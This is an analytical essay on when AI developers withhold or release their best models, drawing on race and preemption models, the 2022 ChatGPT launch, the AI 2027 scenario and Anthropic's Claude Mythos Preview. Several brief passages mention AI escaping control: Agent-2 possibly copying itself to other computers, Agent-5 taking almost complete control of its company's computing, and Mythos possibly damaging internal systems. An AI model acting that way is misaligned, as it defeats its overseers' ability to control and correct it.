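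More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capability. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut back on safety if they learn that they are close. In an example with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies to fewer races than their model suggests.

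During the Cold War, for example, President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then pushed the delayed programme forward, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

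Soviet claims about long-range missiles had a different effect. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it. Still, if an AI company announces a powerful model and lets nobody test it, its rivals may likewise respond to what they imagine the company has.

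*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can choose when to use their technology, unlike Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. States learn more over time, which makes any given version safer. Waiting therefore reduces the danger but gives the rival a chance to act first.

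Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard usually won't use a technology it doesn't fully understand if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or too weak to have much chance of winning. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind will use it, because it has no other way to win. In that situation, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. The formula *D*/*e* implies the opposite, that a close race is the most dangerous kind.

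In models of an AI race, safety research can also backfire. In one example, both states avoid using the most powerful versions of their AI as long as each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If research reduces that chance to just under 17%, both states use those versions immediately, and the total risk rises. Only a larger reduction would make the race safer overall.

The weaker version in this model resembles a weakened public AI model, since in both cases the owner has something better and chooses not to use it on others. But Stafford and colleagues study states that use technology to gain power over a rival. The closest equivalent for a company may be using an AI model in its own research, which it can do without selling anything.

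### Whether the prize is worth racing for

States could also agree to stop racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI.

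Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than the victory of a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues let it be much worse. They measure the cost of losing control against the benefit of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The outcome depends on this cost. With two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

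| Cost of losing control | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses, whatever the other does |

In the middle range, a moratorium is possible only if the states trust each other. If one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that it pauses while the other races to catch up.

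Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government considers losing control 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, let alone 8.9 times. A moratorium would stop development as well as release, whereas a company that withholds a model can go on developing the next one.

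In all of these models, the winner gets a large prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that winning a real race would bring a decisive advantage in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which Roussel and colleagues cite as an important challenge to that assumption. The advantage might not be decisive because a country that lost the race would still have its army and any nuclear weapons, and it might build a similar AI a few months later.

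The models can account for the objection. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a less decisive victory means lower enmity, because the loser has less to fear. With a lead of 0.3, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6, and reducing enmity to 0.3 allows the leader to be completely safe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds in the table fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so states would agree to pause more readily. A smaller prize also weakens the case for withholding a model, because a developer gains less by protecting its lead but gives up the same revenue.

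But people act on what they believe the prize is. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", as quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A government that believes this will race even if the belief is wrong. For companies, the size of the prize depends largely on whether AI research compounds, which is still unsettled.

### When firms reveal a secret innovation

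Economists have studied a closely related decision, mostly about patents. A firm with a secret invention can patent it now, or keep improving it and patent something better later. If it waits, a rival may patent first. Economists call this a preemption game.

Suppose an invention is worth $100 million today and would be worth $130 million after another year of research that costs $5 million. If a rival patents first, the firm's work is worth $20 million. Ignoring interest, waiting is worth $125 million minus $110 million times the chance that the rival wins. That is more than $100 million if the chance is below about 23%.

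*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose inventions improve at unpredictable moments and who can't see each other's progress. Each firm patents once its invention is valuable enough, but it will settle for a less valuable invention as time passes because it grows more worried that its rival is about to patent. A rival that hasn't patented after a month has probably not got far, but after two years it may have made a good deal of progress and be close to patenting.

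If the firms can see each other's progress, they patent much sooner. Each would file a little early to avoid losing, which gives the other a reason to file even earlier. Secrecy weakens this reaction because neither firm knows how close the other is. Firms then wait longer on average, so the inventions they reveal are bigger but come less often.

For AI, this suggests that a developer will hold its models back for longer if rivals cannot see what it has. Leaks should lead to earlier releases with less improvement between them. The public would then get a steady series of slightly better models, much as it would if developers were selling weakened versions of their best ones. But here developers would be releasing nearly everything they had, for fear that a rival would release it first. A steady series of releases is therefore poor evidence that a company is keeping a much better model for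 itself.

Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that firms wait longer to reveal an invention when turning it into a product is expensive, and reveal it sooner when continuing the research is expensive. In their model, a secret invention earns nothing. But an AI model that speeds up its developer's research is useful while it is still secret. This has the same effect as making the research cheaper, so it should lengthen the wait.

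Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patents can delay disclosure when research is expensive compared with bringing the invention to market, because they can raise the value of waiting for a better invention more than they raise the value of today's. By the same logic, weak protection against distillation could lead AI developers to release sooner. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected fear of copying to delay release instead. They were thinking of companies that can use a model without selling it, whereas Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that firms can profit only by revealing what they have.

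Two firms that shared their information and profits would wait longer than competitors because they would have no rival to fear, at least if the value of one firm's patent did not affect the other's profits. This supports Davidson and Hadshar's worry that a single merged AGI project would feel little pressure to release its best systems. Secrecy benefits competing firms by bringing their wait closer to that of firms that share. Hopenhayn and Squintani expect that consumers probably lose when secrecy delays new products or new competitors.

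Firms may not know whether they have a rival. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, studied competitors who become active at secret times and reveal themselves only by making a move. They too found that private information tends to reduce what firms lose by moving too early.

The evidence for these models is mostly indirect. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that growing industrial espionage may help explain why firms have patented faster since the mid-1980s, but they accept that changes in American law and more productive research may also have contributed. Patents are also an imperfect analogy for AI models. In the basic race model, a patent ends the race and the winner reveals its invention. But an AI company can sell access to a model without revealing its parameters, and can train the next model while selling the current one.

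### Which results concern release

Most of the race models are about how carefully teams build AI, and they bear on release only if something is added to them.

| Model | What each player decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to give up | Safety effort only |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much safety to give up when luck matters | Safety effort, and the effect of showing or hiding capability |
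| Han and colleagues | Whether to be careful or careless | Safety effort, with automatic sales |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether to race or pause | Development only |
| Stafford and colleagues | When to use a technology, and which version | Use against a rival, but not sale |
| *The IAEA Solution* | Whether to share discoveries in return for restraint | Sharing with a rival |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | When to reveal an invention | Release, but not internal use |
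| Bobtcheff and Mariotti | When to make a first move | Timing, but not internal use |

None of them includes a developer that can sell one model, keep a better one and use it to build the next.

Secrecy also has different effects in the two groups of models. In a preemption game, it delays release, so customers wait longer for better products, while in a close and highly decisive race it can keep the leader from cutting corners on safety. Requiring companies to disclose what their internal AI models can do might therefore get better models to the public sooner but make the race to build the next ones more dangerous.

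## How the release of ChatGPT in 2022 ended rivals' caution

At the start of November 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a language model that the public could not use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within four months all three companies had given outsiders access to those models or versions of them. The episode is the main historical evidence that a developer will struggle to withhold a model for long once a rival offers something similar.

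### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Three years earlier, OpenAI had kept its best model, GPT-2, from the public for nine months and lost little by doing so. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version with it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

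OpenAI knew that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many organisations published one at first, and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
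| February | 124 million | The full model is too easy to misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

By November, other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI released its full model partly to complete its test of staged release. It also had results from a Cornell University survey, in which people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version. Releasing the full model therefore added little danger from more believable text.

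The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the caution was necessary. The delay may have prevented some harm, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Some misuse could also have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI's own detector identified only about 95% of the full model's text.

According to OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed its example and released models in stages. An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but he later changed his mind, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also replicated GPT-2 in August 2019. But hardly anyone was paying for text-generating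 models that year, so a group that delayed a release had few customers to lose.

### The models held back in 2022

Google showed LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, in May 2021. In August 2022 it began letting small groups try a limited version, warning that the model could give false or offensive answers. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's staff asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, replied that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a small startup's, CNBC reported in December 2022.

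Google later gave a similar explanation. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a conference in 2025 that its chatbot still had too many faults at the time, and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. If he is right, ChatGPT hurried Google less than the dates suggest. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could mean fewer people see its search advertisements.

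Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public, as the company explained in *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. Anthropic said that it generally avoided publishing work that would speed up AI progress, and that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

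Amodei has since put more weight on the danger of a race. In 2024, Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, that Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei suspected he had been right to wait, but said "it's not totally clear-cut". In a podcast interview that NDTV covered in February 2026, he said Anthropic released Claude once someone else had started the arms race. He thought that by waiting, Anthropic had probably gained the world a few months and probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

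The later accounts are consistent with the first, but they come from a company that markets itself partly on its caution. The 2023 statement is better evidence because it links the release to what rivals were offering, and Anthropic made it soon after the events. CSET has studied language-model releases as possible costly signals, meaning actions that reveal a company's intentions because they are expensive to fake. Anthropic's delay is a plausible example, since Perrigo estimates that it cost the company billions of dollars. But Anthropic had only about 50 employees in 2022, so it might have struggled to serve millions of users even if it had wanted to.

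OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and improving it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "acceleration risk" as one reason for the wait, meaning the danger that the release would speed up a race in which developers lowered their safety standards. OpenAI consulted forecasters, who expected a further six-month delay to reduce this risk. OpenAI released the model without that delay and did not explain why in the report.

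OpenAI gave these reasons when it released GPT-4, when it already knew how popular ChatGPT had become. It also used the wait to improve the model. In its announcement, OpenAI credited lessons from ChatGPT and its own testing for improvements in GPT-4's accuracy and its refusal of improper requests.

### From ChatGPT to Bard, Claude and GPT-4

| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public | 0 |
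| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot running on a small version of LaMDA | 68 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft opens a preview of a new Bing, which it later says runs on GPT-4 | 69 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic launches Claude | 104 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google begins letting the public use Bard | 111 |

ChatGPT was not OpenAI's best model. It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's business customers could already use similar models. The company called the launch a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had also worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. That worry may have contributed to the release that started the race.

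OpenAI won those first users without releasing its best model. No rival was offering anything clearly better than ChatGPT, so OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for ten more weeks, until Microsoft's preview. During those weeks, OpenAI was in the position of a developer that leads its rivals and sells a weaker model while keeping a stronger one.

Of the three later releases, Claude's is the clearest evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic itself connected the decision to what was already public. Google's is nearly as clear, since the company announced Bard less than seven weeks after The New York Times reported, in December 2022, that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. GPT-4's is the weakest evidence, because OpenAI was already ahead and may simply have finished its tests.

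Google also held back its strongest version of LaMDA. It launched Bard with a smaller one that needed less computing power, so that it could serve more people. Its worry about its reputation proved reasonable. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in promotional material, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

### Why one company's release changes the decision for others

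A company that holds back its product may prevent a race, but only until a rival launches. After that, holding back loses sales without keeping the technology out of use. Suppose a company values avoiding a race at $500 million and could earn $300 million by selling. It holds back. If a rival then launches, the race has begun and the $500 million benefit is gone. Even if competition cuts the company's possible earnings to $200 million, it now does better by selling, although its attitude to risk hasn't changed.

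Amodei told Perrigo that the decision resembled a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But Anthropic waited while nobody else was selling and released once somebody was. That fits a different game better, one like Roussel and colleagues' middle range, where states pause only if they expect the other to pause. Companies that behave this way could all hold back if each trusted the rest, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would need outside enforcement.

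Trust is harder to maintain among more companies, because one launch is enough to end the restraint. If each company has a 10% chance of launching in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one launches is 27% with three companies and 65% with ten.

A company that keeps waiting after a rival's launch can lose users, investment and researchers as well as sales. Users get used to the rival's product, as Amodei believes happened to Anthropic in the consumer market. Investors put their money into companies with visible products, and ChatGPT set off a rush of investment across the industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who helped develop LaMDA, left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release their chatbot, and founded a company that did offer one.

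Waiting can still do some good after the first launch, because each extra competitor adds to the pressure on the others, and a company that delays has more time to find faults in its own model. Anthropic's estimate that the world gained a few months covers only the time before the race began. Nobody can check that estimate, because another company might have launched first even if Anthropic had never trained Claude.

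### How long a lead lasts

The pressure to release seems to have continued after the first rush, though the evidence from the Epoch Capabilities Index is only a partial test. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a record of which model had the highest score on the index at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, and the median leader since GPT-4 has lasted about seven weeks.

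A short lead makes delay expensive. Suppose a rival will overtake a finished model on a fixed date, and the model earns extra money only while it is the best on sale. If that date is about 50 weeks away, as it was for GPT-4 at launch, waiting four weeks costs the developer 8% of the extra income. If it is seven weeks away, the same wait costs 57%. A six-month delay would cost the developer all the extra income, because a typical model would have lost its lead before it went on sale.

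The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the shorter leads as a sign of much fiercer competition, but notes that the improvements from one leader to the next have become smaller. The median of seven weeks applies to models, and a company's lead can last longer. OpenAI's o1-mini led the index for 96 days from September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, which kept the company in first place for more than six months. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes of lead between companies since March 2023.

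Some of the changes are also too small for customers to notice, because Epoch counts any increase in the score. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch's July table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. The uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide, so the two models are effectively tied. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch also changed its method in November, and the dates of past leads may shift again.

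Even with these corrections, no company has come close to matching GPT-4's year-long lead. A developer that pauses for half a year today should expect at least one rival to pass its public model. This gives it a strong reason to release something, but not necessarily its best model.

The index can't show whether developers are withholding better models. Epoch dates GPT-4's lead from March 2023, though the model had existed since August 2022. Epoch also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. A company could top the index every few months with models it had finished long before. The rapid changes in the lead show how fast a public model must improve to stay competitive, but the gap between internal and public models could still be small or large.

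### What was different about 2022

The models that companies withheld in 2022 could do little to help build their successors. On coding problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Research code is usually much longer than the solutions to these problems, and a researcher must also decide which experiments are worth running.

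Anthropic got some value from using these models privately. It used Claude for safety research, and in March 2023 it already saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development, including coding models that made its researchers more productive. But these gains were small compared with the billions of dollars in business it may have given up.

The episode is therefore good evidence about models whose value comes mostly from customers, but weaker evidence about a model that can do much of its developer's research. In 2022, a rival's launch took away the main benefit of holding back. It would not stop a developer from using a better model for research in private, which the interviewed researchers thought might be worth more than sales. The developer could respond to the launch by offering the public an older model and keeping the newer one, as OpenAI did when it pre-empted its rivals in November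 2022.

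## The AI 2027 scenario, in which the public gets the smaller model

The best-known account of a developer that sells one AI model and keeps a better one is *AI 2027*, a work of fiction by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until AI has transformed the world. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, so it has a better model to hold back but still has competitors to worry about.

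### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

OpenBrain starts with a public model, Agent-0, and a better internal one, Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research. By early 2026, the company is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with Agent-1 than it would without AI. Several rivals then match or beat Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, its best model.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain does | What prompts it |
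|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Sells Agent-1 | Rivals' public models match or beat Agent-0 |
| Late 2026 | Sells Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | Rivals seem to be catching up |
| January 2027 | Keeps Agent-2 | Officially its dangers, but mainly a wish to concentrate on research |
| March 2027 | Keeps Agent-3 | No separate reason given |
| July 2027 | Sells Agent-3-mini, weaker and ten times cheaper than Agent-3 | Rivals' new models approach what OpenBrain had in January |
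| September 2027 | Keeps Agent-4 | No separate reason given |

Agent-1-mini is an ordinary price cut, though it is easy to mistake for a weakened model. The public already has Agent-1 when the mini version is released. AI 2027 describes the mini version as ten times cheaper and easier to adapt to particular jobs, but doesn't specify how much less it can do. The scenario also cites an estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about seven months, roughly the time between the two releases.

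OpenBrain used Agent-1 privately before selling it, but the scenario's first explicit decision to withhold a model comes in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other computers and survive there if it escaped. The company decides not to release the model, and AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing that decision. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues add two practical reasons: further training is still improving Agent-2 a great deal, and companies often take a few months to test a model before selling it. Only about 200 employees, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do.

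In July, rivals release models nearly as capable as the ones OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and starts selling Agent-3-mini, which is better than a typical OpenBrain employee and far ahead of anything else the public can buy.

The July release makes the January safety explanation less convincing. Outside evaluators receive Agent-3-mini a week before launch and conclude that it is extremely dangerous, because an altered version could help amateurs design a biological weapon. OpenBrain sells it anyway, and its rivals' launches determine when. There is one safeguard: while the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, users find it very hard to trick it into helping with such requests.

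After July, the gap between OpenBrain's internal and public models grows quickly. In September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working on AI research, and they make about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress each week. At that pace, a public model eight weeks behind would lack about eight years of such progress, although Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Agent-4 to hit limits soon.

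In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and the public gets Agent-5 in mid-2028, some months after the company starts using it. By then Agent-5 has almost complete control of the company's computing, so the release is weak evidence of what a company run by people would choose.

OpenBrain always keeps some models on sale. The current web edition of *AI 2027* puts its 2026 revenue at $35 billion and its computing costs at $40 billion. A company with those finances could withhold its best model, but it would struggle to pay for computing if it withheld every model.

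### How the authors have graded the scenario

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, so the scenario shouldn't be read as a confident forecast of these particular decisions. If it had a 70% chance of being right about each of OpenBrain's first five decisions, independently of the others, it would have a 17% chance of being right about all five.

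AI 2027 comes from a research group called the AI Futures Project, which has checked the scenario's predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the things the group could measure ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group raised this estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. In November, the group published a further update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

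The detailed grading did not cover the release pattern, because it dealt with predictions for 2025 and OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026. The closest it came was a remark that companies now release new models more often. The later figure of 70–90% measures the speed of AI progress, which could match the prediction even if companies sold access to every model they had.

Two of the other grades do matter for the release pattern. The authors now put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months instead of three to nine. They also found that AI had sped up AI research less than they predicted, which weakens OpenBrain's main reason for keeping Agent-2.

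A reader commented under the assessment that it had ignored the gap between internal and public models. The reader guessed that customers now got the best coding models only about a month late. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and did not seem to have had it when Opus 4.5 launched. The reader admitted to speculating, and outsiders could not check the guess.

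It is also too early to test the scenario's central claim about release. By December 2026, 20 months after publication, a world moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace would have reached only the scenario's June to October 2026, before OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. Real developers were already withholding some models by then, but their motives have to be established from other evidence.

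### A worked example of the release decision

*AI 2027* describes what OpenBrain does but does not calculate whether it is profitable. The following invented example shows how a company could do best by selling a model that is better than its rival's but worse than its own best.

Suppose that the leader's internal model has a capability of 100 and its rival's public model has a capability of 80. The leader can release a model *x* points above the rival's. Customers pay for the advantage, so the leader earns *x*. But the release also exposes know-how, because rivals can copy some of the model's ability by distillation and can see what is possible. Suppose this costs the leader *x*²/20. Its gain is then

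*x* − *x*²/20

The cost grows faster than the income because the further a model is ahead of the rival's, the more it reveals that the rival doesn't already know. With an advantage of 5, the leader gains 5 − 1.25, or 3.75. With an advantage of 10, it gains 10 − 5, or 5. The gain falls back to 3.75 at an advantage of 15 and to zero at 20, where the cost equals the income.

The best choice is therefore an advantage of 10. The public gets a model with a capability of 90, and the leader keeps the other 10 points to itself. The same rule gives the leader's choice for other rivals:

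| Rival's public model | Leader's public model | Hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 85 | 95 | 5 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 |

As the rival improves from 80 to 85 and then 90, the leader releases a model at 95 and then one at 100. The public sees steady progress, but the leader hasn't trained a new model. If the rival were much weaker, at 60, the leader would hold back 30 points.

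In practice the leader would also improve its internal model. If that model went from 100 to 110 and then 120 while the rival went from 80 to 85 and then 90, the public would still get 90, 95 and 100. The gap between the internal and public models would grow from 10 to 15 and then 20. This is close to what happens in *AI 2027*, where the public models keep improving but fall further behind the internal ones.

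If the lead is small, the leader releases its best model. Suppose 20 points correspond to six months of progress, the middle of the range the scenario gives for OpenBrain's lead. A two-month lead would then be worth less than seven points, short of the 10-point advantage the leader wants. If the AI Futures Project's newer estimate of the lead is right and applies to internal models too, the example predicts no hidden gap.

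That second condition matters because, in the example, the leader's public model is 10 points above the rival's whether the leader is hiding 10 points or 30.

### When the leader would release everything

The leader's choice depends on the cost of exposure. If copying is harder and the cost is only *x*²/40, the best advantage doubles to 20, so the leader releases its 100-point model immediately and gains 10. It has no reason to release the improvement in stages, because customers pay for the size of the advantage and a bigger advantage now earns more. Anything that makes models harder to copy should therefore give the public a better model.

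However, customers may not pay in proportion to a model's advantage. If most of them buy whichever model is best, a one-point lead earns almost as much as a 20-point lead. The leader would then release a model barely better than its rival's and keep nearly all of its lead private. Customers with hard problems, such as a laboratory that needs a proof no other model can find, are more likely to pay for a large advantage. A company with many such customers has more reason to sell its best model.

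The pattern is also fragile when two companies are equally strong. Suppose both have 100-point models and sell 80-point ones. Either could gain 5 by releasing a 90-point model. The other's best reply would be to release its 100-point model, and the first would then have to do the same to keep its customers. After these three releases, both companies are selling their best models and neither has an advantage.

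Both companies might foresee this and hold back without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose that if both companies released everything, each would be worse off by 1 a month than if both had stayed at 80, because smaller competitors would copy their best work. A company that broke the arrangement would gain 5 once, so holding back is the better choice if it expects the arrangement to last more than five months. If the other company took twice as long to respond, the gain would be about 10, and the arrangement would have to last more than ten months.

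Having models in reserve helps sustain such an arrangement, because if one company breaks it, the others can respond immediately instead of spending months on training. But a developer that gives its models away, or badly needs money this quarter, may not care about the losses that follow from breaking it. The leader on Epoch AI's index changes rapidly, which doesn't look much like companies avoiding competition, although they could still be holding something back while overtaking one another in small steps.

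*The AGI Race That Might Not Be a Race*, a forum post by razodactyl, describes a more extreme scenario in which every major company already has AGI and releases only small improvements, each believing that the others are behind. The post offers no evidence, and razodactyl wrote it with help from ChatGPT.

Mistaken beliefs alone would not keep such a secret for long. Each company still wants a better public model than its rivals have, even if it thinks they are weak. In the example, two companies with 20 hidden points each would use them up in three releases. If each release beat the other company's model by only one point, they would need 21 releases between them, which could take nearly two years at one release a month. But every company would have to keep its steps that small, even though any of them could win customers with a larger one.

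### A better model in reserve as a deterrent

A company with no close rival may still want an unreleased model to discourage others from entering the market. Suppose the leader sells a 90-point model and has a 100-point one ready. A newcomer could spend $10 billion to build a 95-point model. It would bring in $15 billion if the leader did nothing, but only $4 billion if the leader released its better model. The newcomer should stay out if it thinks the chance of that release is above about 45%.

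The threat is believable in the worked example because a leader facing a 95-point model would gain 3.75 by releasing its 100-point one. Selling the 100-point model from the start would also discourage the newcomer, but it would give the newcomer something to copy.

A model can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, so a company that wanted deterrence would announce its unreleased model, publish some results and perhaps let a few trusted outsiders test it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, so deterrence can't explain its behavior. OpenAI's 2025 announcement of its mathematics model could have had a deterrent effect, though that isn't evidence that OpenAI intended one.

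Deterrence probably works less well for AGI than for ordinary products. It discourages companies that hope to recover their costs from sales. A company that wants AGI mainly to speed up its own research could build it even if it expected to sell little, and a government that won't rely on a foreign model might fund its own at a loss. Large customers may also buy from the second-best supplier to avoid depending on a single company. A newcomer that hears about a powerful unreleased model may speed up instead of giving up.

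### Small models that simply cost less to run

Companies also have an ordinary reason to sell small models. A smaller model does less calculation for each word it produces, so the same chips can serve more customers. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that OpenBrain designs Agent-3-mini to be efficient so that serving the public doesn't slow the company's internal work. They don't say OpenBrain made it weaker to protect its lead.

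Serving customers a smaller model would save OpenBrain a lot of computing. *AI 2027* has the company using 6% of its computing in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. If customers wanted the same amount of work done, serving them with Agent-3 would take another 6%. A model that needs a tenth as much computing would take only 0.6%, and the difference would be enough to run 225,000 more copies of Agent-3 for research.

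Many customers would choose the small model anyway. If the large model costs $10 a try and succeeds at a task 95% of the time, each success costs about $10.50. If the small one costs $1 a try and succeeds 85% of the time, each success costs about $1.20. As long as customers can easily spot a failure and try again, the small model is the better buy. The large one is worth its price only where failures are expensive or hard to notice, or where the small one never succeeds.

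The sale of a small model is not by itself evidence that a company is weakening what the public gets. Whether the company also sells its large model is better evidence. If running costs were the only obstacle, it could charge more for the large model, such as ten times as much for Agent-1 as for Agent-1-mini, and let customers decide. A refusal to sell at any price needs another explanation, because even a chip shortage better explains high prices and usage limits.

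The public model's weaknesses also offer evidence about the company's reasons. Making a model smaller usually makes it somewhat worse at hard problems in every field. If the public model matched the internal one in law, medicine and ordinary programming but was much worse at designing AI experiments, that would suggest the company had deliberately withheld that ability. A sharp drop only in biology or hacking would suggest that safety was the reason. Outsiders could make this comparison only if the company gave them access to both models.

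Deliberate weakening is clearest when a company restricts a full-sized model, because the company still pays the full cost of running it. Outsiders can sometimes guess a model's size from its speed and price, although faster chips and generous discounts make such guesses unreliable. The company's own use of its models is better evidence. If its engineers choose the small model for routine work, they are treating it as a way to save money.

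By these tests, OpenBrain makes two separate decisions in July 2027. It makes Agent-3-mini small to save computing power, and it refuses to sell Agent-3 because it wants the larger model for its own research. A real company might do the same and truthfully describe only the first decision.

Company records showing when the small model passed its final tests and when it went on sale would help tell these explanations apart. If a company finishes a cheap model in May but sells it only when a rival launches in July, running costs can't explain the wait, unless the company spent that time finding the chips to serve the model.

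## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld from general sale

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it declined to sell to the public. It published its reasons, many of the model's test results, and the names of the main organisations for which it made an exception.

### From internal use to general sale

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report, says the company's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February. For the first time, the company had set aside 24 hours to check a model for harmful behaviour before giving it to staff, because the model might damage internal systems. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced the model and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

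| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first wide internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model | 51 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos | 105 |

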